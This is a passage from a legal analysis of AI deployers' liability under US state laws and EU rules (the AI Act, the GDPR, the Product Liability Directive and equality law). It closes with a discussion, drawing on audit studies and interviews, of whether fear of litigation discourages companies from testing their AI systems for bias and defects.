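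The employment rules in California, Connecticut and Illinois are probably the hardest for federal law to displace, because they apply general discrimination law to AI and Title VII expressly allows for state discrimination laws. If a future federal statute overrode the provisions on testing, an applicant could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim and ask for the test results.

### What testing changes under each law

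A company that hires in several states cannot easily run a different testing programme in each. The factors in California's employment rule are the most demanding guide to what a court will examine in a lawsuit, so a programme designed around them should also work reasonably well in other states.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What testing does for the deployer | What its absence does |
|---|---|---|---|
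| California employment rules | Applicants, workers and the state | Counts as evidence, depending on its quality, results and the response | Counts as evidence against the deployer |
| Connecticut SB 5, discrimination provision | Applicants and workers, through the state commission and then the courts | The commission or court may consider it | Not mentioned, though a complainant can still raise it |
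| Texas AI act | The attorney general | Provides a defence if it uncovers the violation | No penalty in itself, but the testing defence is unavailable |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | The attorney general | Would have helped to earn a presumption of care, or a defence after a cure | A missing impact assessment would have been a violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 2027) | The attorney general; discrimination claims continue under existing law | No defence under the act, but may reduce the deployer's share of fault | No violation, but may increase that share |
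| California privacy rules | The privacy agency and the attorney general | Supports the required risk assessment | A missing risk assessment is a violation |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Workers and the state | No stated effect, but can reveal a problem in time to fix it | No stated effect |

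## European rules on assessment, disclosure and proof

European law requires deployers to write assessments more often than American law does, but it gives injured people fewer ways to obtain them. Some of the rules are regulations, which apply directly in all 27 EU member states, and others are directives, which each state must write into its own law. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets both, while national courts hear the claims and award damages.

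### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions on public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside certification under the laws in Annex I, or because they help keep such a product safe.

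Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the national regulator. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

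These reports would show when a deployer learned of a danger, and the regulator would hold a copy. The rule on logs is less useful to an injured person, because a deployer only has to keep the logs it controls for six months and a claimant may have three years or more to sue. Data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a deployer that wants its logs available for a later lawsuit should record why it needs to keep them longer.

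The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. This amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A further exemption covers any model of a system that a vendor put on the market before the relevant date. Private deployers can keep using it without these duties until its design changes significantly. Suppose the parcel company has a German branch that bought its hiring tool in 2026. The branch could still use the tool in 2029 with no duties under Article 26, unless the vendor had made a major update. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

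### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers will also have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The parcel company, as an ordinary private employer, would not have to carry out this assessment for its hiring tool.

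The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives health care as an example of a public service that private organisations may provide, but Article 27 requires an assessment for only some medical systems. A clinic that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients would need one, because Annex III lists that use. AI that reads X-rays is normally exempt because it is high-risk as a medical device under Annex I.

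The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms it may cause them
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must use a template from the Commission's AI Office to send the results of the assessment to the regulator, and must update the assessment when the facts change. It does not have to measure error rates or compare outcomes between groups, so an assessment can be complete without any test results. Completing the assessment creates no presumption of reasonable care, unlike completing an impact assessment under Colorado's repealed act. The penalty for skipping it is less certain than for other breaches, because the Act's list of duties that carry fines of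 up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover includes Article 26 but not Article 27. This leaves the penalty mainly to national law.

The Act does not give the people affected a right to see the assessment. National equality bodies can ask the regulator for it, and under the Omnibus the regulator must obtain it from the deployer if necessary.

The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to bias testing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, so many European companies could not easily test for racial bias. A new Article 4a allows, but does not require, deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. The deployer may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else and must delete it once the bias is corrected. Deployers that rely on the article should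 therefore keep their aggregate results and a description of their method, because the underlying data may have been deleted before anyone sues. Age and sex are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the parcel company's test of 3 March would not have needed this permission.

### Data protection impact assessments

The AI Act's assessment is a year away, but a similar duty has applied since May 2018. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The article specifically includes large-scale use of health data, and systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for decisions that significantly affect them. A company that scores job applicants, or a hospital that runs patients' scans through AI, would find it hard to argue that it needs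 no assessment.

The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. An organisation that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

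| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Since May 2018 |
| Monitoring, logs and incident reports | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | From 2 December 2027 |

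A deployer that needs both assessments can reuse the relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The GDPR does not require the deployer to publish this assessment, but the authority can demand it, and a national court may order its disclosure in a lawsuit. The assessment could then help prove that the company had foreseen the harm, as it could in an American negligence case.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

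Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the vendor's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer would do the last of these by configuring a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The vendor's duties include risk management, technical documentation and testing.

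The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this means supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer with the chatbot could then have all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

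It is often unclear how much change to an AI system counts as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, described guidelines on this point as still in preparation.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Changes to a system that turn a deployer into a provider expose the deployer to regulators, and similar changes can also make it liable to injured people under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

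Liability under the directive is strict, as in American product liability law. The directive's definition of a product includes software, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of its intended users.

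The manufacturer is the main defendant. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, has a system made and sells it under its own name, or puts its brand on someone else's system. It also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

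The directive does not normally cover a deployer that only uses a system it bought. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a defective heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a French hospital. The Court of Justice held that the earlier directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that used equipment it had not made. France could still hold the hospital liable without fault under its own law.

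Liability covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A claimant can also recover resulting financial losses, such as wages lost after an injury. Compensation for pain and distress depends on national law. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so a cap like the $60,000 one in the parcel company's contract would affect only what the businesses owe each other.

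### Disclosure, presumptions and defences

Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This is much narrower than American discovery, because the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also consider trade secrets, though it can protect them with confidentiality measures instead of refusing disclosure. It can require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which could prevent the company from answering a request with millions of raw log entries.

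Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, still faces excessive difficulties in proving it because the technology is too complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s new product liability directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on them, and that participants at its roundtable warned of inconsistent national laws and more litigation. The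 request is reasonable because "excessive difficulties" could describe a few AI cases or nearly all of them.

Article 11 gives manufacturers several defences. A manufacturer avoids liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. It also avoids liability if it shows that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company's ignorance of its own product is no defence. Member states may depart from this second defence. Inside Privacy, a law blog, lists nine states that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

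### Which member states have acted

The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026, and many states will miss it. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive* lists adoption by Lithuania on 25 June 2026 and by Croatia on 7 July. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. It passed the bill that week, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

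Before the German vote, Reed Smith's survey counted twelve states with draft laws, including Germany, and placed the Netherlands and Slovakia among the furthest advanced. It put Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania at an early stage. Austria has since consulted on a draft, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

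A patient generally cannot invoke a directive directly against a private clinic. In a country that misses the deadline, the court would have to interpret existing national law as closely to the directive as that law's wording allows. In January 2027, two patients with the same injury could therefore have quite different rights to evidence, depending on whether their clinic is in Germany or Austria.

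### A clinic that modifies its software

Suppose a private clinic in Germany buys software that finds fractures in adults' X-rays. In 2027 it retrains the model on its own images and starts using it for children, which the vendor never intended. In February 2028 the software marks a nine-year-old girl's wrist as normal. The doctor relies on it and sends her home. She has a fracture near the growing end of the bone, and the wrist heals crooked.

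The clinic has probably become a manufacturer, because it changed the software's purpose and created a risk that the vendor's assessment did not cover. The modified software is better read as a new product, since the directive starts a new ten-year liability period for it. The clinic might object that it never put a product into service, because the directive uses that term for a product's first use when nobody has previously placed it on the market. But the Court of Justice took a broad view of a similar term, "put into circulation" in the 1985 directive, in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had prepared a defective fluid for its own use in a kidney transplant, and the Court held that using it in treatment was enough to put it into circulation.

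The girl's parents sue for compensation on her behalf and ask for the clinic's tests. With the X-ray and an expert's opinion that the fracture was visible, they should easily be able to show that the claim is plausible.

The clinic discloses that it tested the retrained software on 200 X-rays of children with known fractures, and that the software missed 30, or 15 per cent. The vendor's manual gives a miss rate of 4 per cent for adults. The parents would use the comparison as evidence that the software was less safe than patients are entitled to expect. The clinic could answer that children's fractures are harder to see, and this would be much stronger if doctors working alone had missed a similar number of the same 200. Careful testing is not a defence to strict liability. The result would also defeat any argument that nobody could have discovered the problem, because the clinic had discovered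 it.

If the software had missed only 6 of the 200, the test would help the clinic argue that it met reasonable expectations. The parents could still try to show that the software fails on this kind of fracture, which might have been rare in the sample.

If the clinic defies a disclosure order, the court must presume that the software was defective. A crooked wrist is a typical result of a missed fracture, so the court would probably presume causation too. The clinic could argue that a presumed defect is not an "established" one, but that reading would leave the presumption with little practical effect. It could also try to prove that the software was safe, but the best evidence is likely to be the tests it withheld. Refusing therefore makes sense only if the clinic has strong independent evidence.

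If the clinic never tested the system, it has no test results to disclose. Article 9 covers only evidence at the clinic's disposal, so the presumption for failing to disclose should not apply. The court could still order the clinic to produce logs, settings and details of the retraining images. According to the directive's preamble, disclosure can include new documents compiled from existing evidence, but that is different from running a new test.

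The clinic would gain little from this. EU medical device law requires evidence that such software is safe. Its rules are lighter for devices that hospitals make or modify for their own use, but the basic safety requirements still apply. If the parents show that the clinic breached a requirement meant to protect patients from missed diagnoses, the court must presume a defect on that ground instead. The AI Act's testing duties could have the same effect once they apply to medical devices in August 2028. The clinic would then have to rebut the presumption without any test results of its own.

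Under a defence specific to companies that modify a product, the clinic is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. The clinic could use this defence if the vendor's image viewer had cropped the edge of the X-ray, but could hardly use it for an error in the model, since retraining may have changed the whole model. Keeping a copy of the original model would let an expert compare it with the retrained one on the girl's X-ray. If both the vendor and the clinic are liable, the parents can claim the full amount from either.

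### What equality law offers

Someone who loses only money or an opportunity cannot claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be strictly liable if an agent injures someone but not if it loses the customer's money. It adds that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes. The rejected applicant at the parcel company's German branch also has to rely on other laws.

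EU equality directives forbid discrimination at work based on sex, race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For sex and race, they also cover access to goods and services. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

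These laws also shift the burden of proof. The applicant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to get without broad discovery. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to provide any information could count towards the presumption. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court had gone further for an opaque pay system. Once women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

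Courts can apply the same reasoning to opaque scoring tools. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that a ranking system used by the delivery company Deliveroo indirectly discriminated against riders. The system lowered the ranking of riders who missed booked shifts or cancelled late, without distinguishing those on strike from those with other reasons. Deliveroo had not shown how the system worked in practice, which counted against it, and the court ordered it to pay €50,000. Records of the system's operation and effects would have given the company evidence to respond with, though they might equally have confirmed the claim.

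Awards to individuals can be small. German law limits compensation to three months' pay for an applicant who would not have got the job anyway, so such an applicant for a job paying €3,000 a month could receive at most €9,000 under that rule.

### GDPR compensation and the right to an explanation

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation, so it can help an applicant who cannot prove discrimination. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove actual damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not be serious. If the parcel company had skipped its impact assessment, an applicant would still have to show what harm that breach had caused her.

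Once a claimant has proved the elements of a GDPR claim, the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The regulation also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A dated impact assessment, with records of the safeguards that followed, is therefore useful evidence for a defendant.

The breach might be an unlawful automated decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. A company may use them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, and it must provide safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the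 decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

In Europe, Workday would have to reconcile its defence in *Mobley*, that recruiters made the decisions, with this ruling. If the parcel company's recruiters rejected 990 of the 1,000 applicants with the lowest scores, a lawyer could argue that they drew strongly on the score. The company would want records of cases in which recruiters considered other information and departed from the score.

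In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

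Such an explanation might show the rejected applicant that the tool had used her graduation year, a fact from which a court could begin to presume age discrimination. Because the right concerns her own data, the explanation would not give her the selection rates of older and younger applicants. It is therefore at best a partial substitute for a bias audit.

GDPR awards are also modest. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of scraped data. At that rate, 10,000 claimants would cost a company €1 million, so the main risk is group claims.

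National fault rules cover some of what remains. They resemble negligence but differ in the losses they compensate. French law allows compensation for almost any loss caused by fault, including financial loss. Germany's main provision protects interests such as health and property, so recovering a purely financial loss usually requires a contract, the breach of a protective statute or intentional wrongdoing. It is not yet clear whether German courts will treat deployers' duties under the AI Act as protective statutes. In both countries, the claimant normally has to prove the deployer's fault without presumptions like those in the product directive.

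### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such fault claims easier to prove. It would have changed how claimants prove fault under national law, for any type of loss that law recognised, without creating strict liability or new duties of care.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the claimant sued. If a defendant refused to comply with an order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. The court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant first had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output had caused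 the damage. For deployers of high-risk systems, the relevant faults were failing to follow the vendor's instructions, including those on monitoring, and feeding the system irrelevant data.

Suppose a lender ignores an instruction to check its credit model every month, and the model wrongly rejects a loan application from a small trader, who then loses a profitable order. The proposal would have helped the trader obtain the monitoring records and link the missing checks to the rejection. The trader would still have had to prove that the loan refusal caused the lost profit, and that national law compensates such a loss.

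The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the decision as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and reports on a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that would also cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed another Socialist member, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal.

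Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no damages. A better argument for withdrawal is that the proposal depended on AI Act duties that will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so legislators could not yet know how well those duties would work in court. The proposal would also have added another set of presumptions while member states were still writing the product directive's rules into law. It would have made less difference to discrimination claims, where equality law already shifts the burden of proof.

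The case against withdrawal is strongest for people like the trader, who have a financial loss, no discrimination claim and no access to the deployer's records. Their chances now depend on national law, which varies among the 27 member states. Under the product directive, a clinic that hides its tests after injuring a patient faces a presumption of defect, but a lender that hides its monitoring records after wrongly rejecting an applicant faces no equivalent EU presumption in an ordinary fault claim.

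## Whether fear of liability discourages testing

Some lawyers argue that testing an AI system adds to a company's legal risk, because the company may have to hand over bad results as evidence. If companies respond by testing less, liability gives them a reason to know less about their systems and leaves the public with more dangerous ones.

The usual reply is that the law also penalises ignorance, through the "should have known" standard in negligence and rules such as those in California on missing bias tests. A company that doesn't test also loses the chance to fix a flaw before it hurts anyone. Both sides describe the law correctly, so whether fear of liability discourages testing depends on how large the penalty is for knowing about a flaw compared with the penalty for not testing.

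### A model of the choice

Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its system has a serious defect. A test costs $0.1 million and always finds the defect if there is one. A fix costs $0.5 million and removes the legal risk. If the defect exists and the deployer does not know about it, the expected legal loss is $2 million. If the deployer knows and does nothing, the expected loss is $6 million, mainly because of punitive damages.

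| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 0.3 × 2 | $0.6 million |
| Test, and fix any defect | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 | $0.25 million |
| Test, and ignore any defect | 0.1 + 0.3 × 6 | $1.9 million |

Testing and fixing is the cheapest choice, even though a known defect left unfixed costs three times as much as an unknown one. It stays cheaper than not testing as long as the fix costs less than about $1.67 million. At that price, the expected cost of testing and fixing is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.67, or about $0.6 million, the same as not testing.

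If a fix would cost more than that limit, the company is better off not knowing about the defect. If it did know, it would pay up to $6 million for a fix to avoid the larger loss. A company facing a $3 million fix therefore has a reason not to look for a defect that it would certainly repair if it found it. If missing tests count against the deployer in law and raise the untested loss to $4 million, the expected cost of not testing is $1.2 million and the limit rises to about $3.67 million, so the same company would test.

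The $6 million figure plays no part in either limit, because the calculation assumes that the company fixes whatever it finds. The penalty for knowing matters when the company doubts that it will. An analyst may find the defect and a sales director may refuse to delay the launch, or the deployer may have bought the system and be unable to retrain it. If q is the probability that the company fixes a defect it has found, testing costs, in millions of dollars:

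0.1 + 0.3 × [0.5q + 6(1 − q)] = 1.9 − 1.65q

This is less than $0.6 million only if q is above 79 per cent. If an unfixed defect cost $2 million whether or not the company knew about it, 22 per cent would be enough. Fear of creating evidence should therefore mainly deter companies that do not trust themselves to act on the results. If the loss without testing were $4 million, the required probability would fall from 79 to 42 per cent.

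Testing is also less attractive after launch, because fixing a defect doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. Suppose the company would still face $1.2 million in claims for past harm after fixing the defect. Testing and fixing would then cost $0.61 million, slightly more than not testing. The model leaves out some benefits of testing, such as the value in court of a test that found nothing wrong. It also leaves out the possibility that a test misses the defect.

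### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to create and publish this kind of evidence. Since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age, so the parcel company's test of 3 March would not satisfy the law.

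The law sets no minimum score and does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly. It also offers no safe harbour from discrimination claims based on the published figures, so an employer with a poor result must publish evidence that future plaintiffs could use against it.

Employers posted very few audits at first. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

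The law's narrow scope makes it impossible to establish whether the other employers were hiding bad results. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

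Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may have no AI hiring tool, may not know about the law, may think its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent the notice privately or posted the documents where applicants are unlikely to find them. Only the seventh reason, that the employer did an audit and decided to withhold it, involves fear of the results. Other employers avoided the tools. One told the researchers that it did not use them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others doing the same.

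In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it without explaining why. This pattern is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results. But the clients who withheld their audits had still carried them out, so their behaviour shows reluctance to publish rather than to test.

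Later counts are larger but no easier to interpret. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected all the audits the team could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. The team found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law. The paper also found that many audits lacked demographic data on some applicants, and that tools which appeared to pass the four-fifths rule might fail it once those applicants were counted.

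Weak enforcement is another explanation for the missing audits. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

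The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day adds up to $547,500 over a year, but an employer that expects no inspection can treat the likely fine as close to zero. It might then skip the audit to save money, without considering lawsuits. To separate this motive from fear of lawsuits, researchers would need to compare employers under the same audit duty, some of them protected from lawsuits over the results. The city has since agreed to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires research into how such tools affect employees.

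### Legal advice inside companies

Interviews can reveal motives that a search of websites cannot. The most detailed interviews come from lending, where companies have tested credit models for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. One lawyer made the basic deterrence argument, that testing that the law doesn't require could add to a company's legal risk.

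Most of the other interviews suggest instead that legal risk is the reason organisations test. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated unit that monitored compliance. One participant said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The same person worried more about regulators' regular examinations than about lawsuits, and said that the company documented its search for fairer models partly to satisfy examiners. Another participant had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would not start until someone required it.

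Legal risk did affect who could see the test results. At several lenders, the people who built a model could not see data on race, and sometimes could not see the test results either. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its engineers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it. The lenders restricted access because they feared claims of intentional discrimination if engineers used race to design a model, not because they feared a test would prove they knew about bias. The effect is much the same, because engineers have trouble fixing a model when they cannot see what is wrong with it.

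Black and colleagues found their participants partly through professional contacts and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their employers' motives too favourably. Since the interviews, the main federal regulator of consumer lending has removed disparate impact from its rules, so the pressure these participants described may have weakened.

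Outside lending, a common obstacle to testing is the lack of data. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related roles. Many could not get the demographic data they needed to test for bias, often because of privacy concerns or internal legal and compliance rules. If a company without this data does not test for bias, that may be only weak evidence that it fears being sued for discrimination.

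Advice about what to write down is easier to document, though the clearest example comes from competition law. In *United States v. Google* (2024), the case over Google's dominance of internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid certain antitrust terms and had let many internal chats auto-delete after 24 hours. Mehta did not sanction Google for this. A company could treat safety findings the same way, but the case does not show that Google did.

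### Meta's restrictions on research

The most specific allegations that a company avoided learning about harm concern Meta. In September 2025, six current and former employees accused it of suppressing research into harm to children, especially on its virtual reality products. According to a letter from ten senators, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), they claimed that Meta's lawyers altered or blocked studies, used attorney-client privilege to conceal research, and required staff to destroy data. They also claimed that researchers surveying teenagers could not ask questions that might lead to talk of dieting or body image.

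According to the letter, the legal staff refused studies partly to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. The federal law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service only if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. Under a rule like this, a company that does not know may owe little or nothing. In the model, the untested loss would fall towards zero and a test would never pay for itself. Avoiding knowledge protects a company less under negligence law, which also covers what the company should have known.

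The employees said the lawyers' reviews began after Congress scrutinised the company over the 2021 leak of its research. The news report *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* also includes their claim that the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability". The timing suggests that leaks and hearings can discourage research as much as lawsuits do.

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson called the employees' examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and said the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to virtual reality since the start of 2022. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), one of the former researchers replied that the six had provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. The number of approved studies is relevant, but it does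 not show whether lawyers controlled which questions researchers could ask in those studies, as alleged. No court has ruled on these particular claims.

In July 2026, Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified to a Tennessee jury about a large internal survey of young Instagram users' harmful experiences. He said Meta had limited access to the findings inside the company and had not disclosed them publicly (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). This is different from refusing to start a study, because Meta had measured the harm. After the 2026 verdicts against Meta, other companies have more reason to ask whether such research is worth the legal risk. No study has yet measured whether they are doing less of it.

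### Environmental audits and patient safety reports

Factories and hospitals faced this problem before AI deployers did, and legislators have tried several ways to protect those that look for their own mistakes. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, though its policy does not make their audits secret. Under the current policy, a company must normally report a violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. If the company meets all the conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

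More than twenty US states passed laws that made environmental audits privileged, gave companies immunity for violations they reported, or did both. A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that companies in those states audited more. This is some evidence that fear of disclosure was not holding them back, although the laws were new and companies may not yet have trusted them.

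Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a more favourable conclusion about immunity in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). They found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if their state gave them immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. The second finding matches the lenders' accounts of their examinations. Short and Toffel counted reports of violations rather than audits, so their results are clearer evidence of when companies disclose violations than of when they look for them.

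In hospitals, protection from disclosure has not been enough to produce complete reporting. The inspector general of the US health department studied Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the patients' records to identify cases of harm, and investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident systems had recorded those cases. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that the systems had captured 14 per cent. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. Protecting reports from disclosure does not solve that problem, and a company would have the same problem if its staff did not recognise a biased result as an incident.

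The discharges came shortly before the rules for the main federal protection took effect. A 2019 report by the same office found that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with the specialised safety organisations that the protection covers. Of these hospitals, 80 per cent said the organisations' feedback had helped prevent further harm. This is encouraging, but it rests on the hospitals' own opinions, and hospitals that saw no benefit were less likely to take part.

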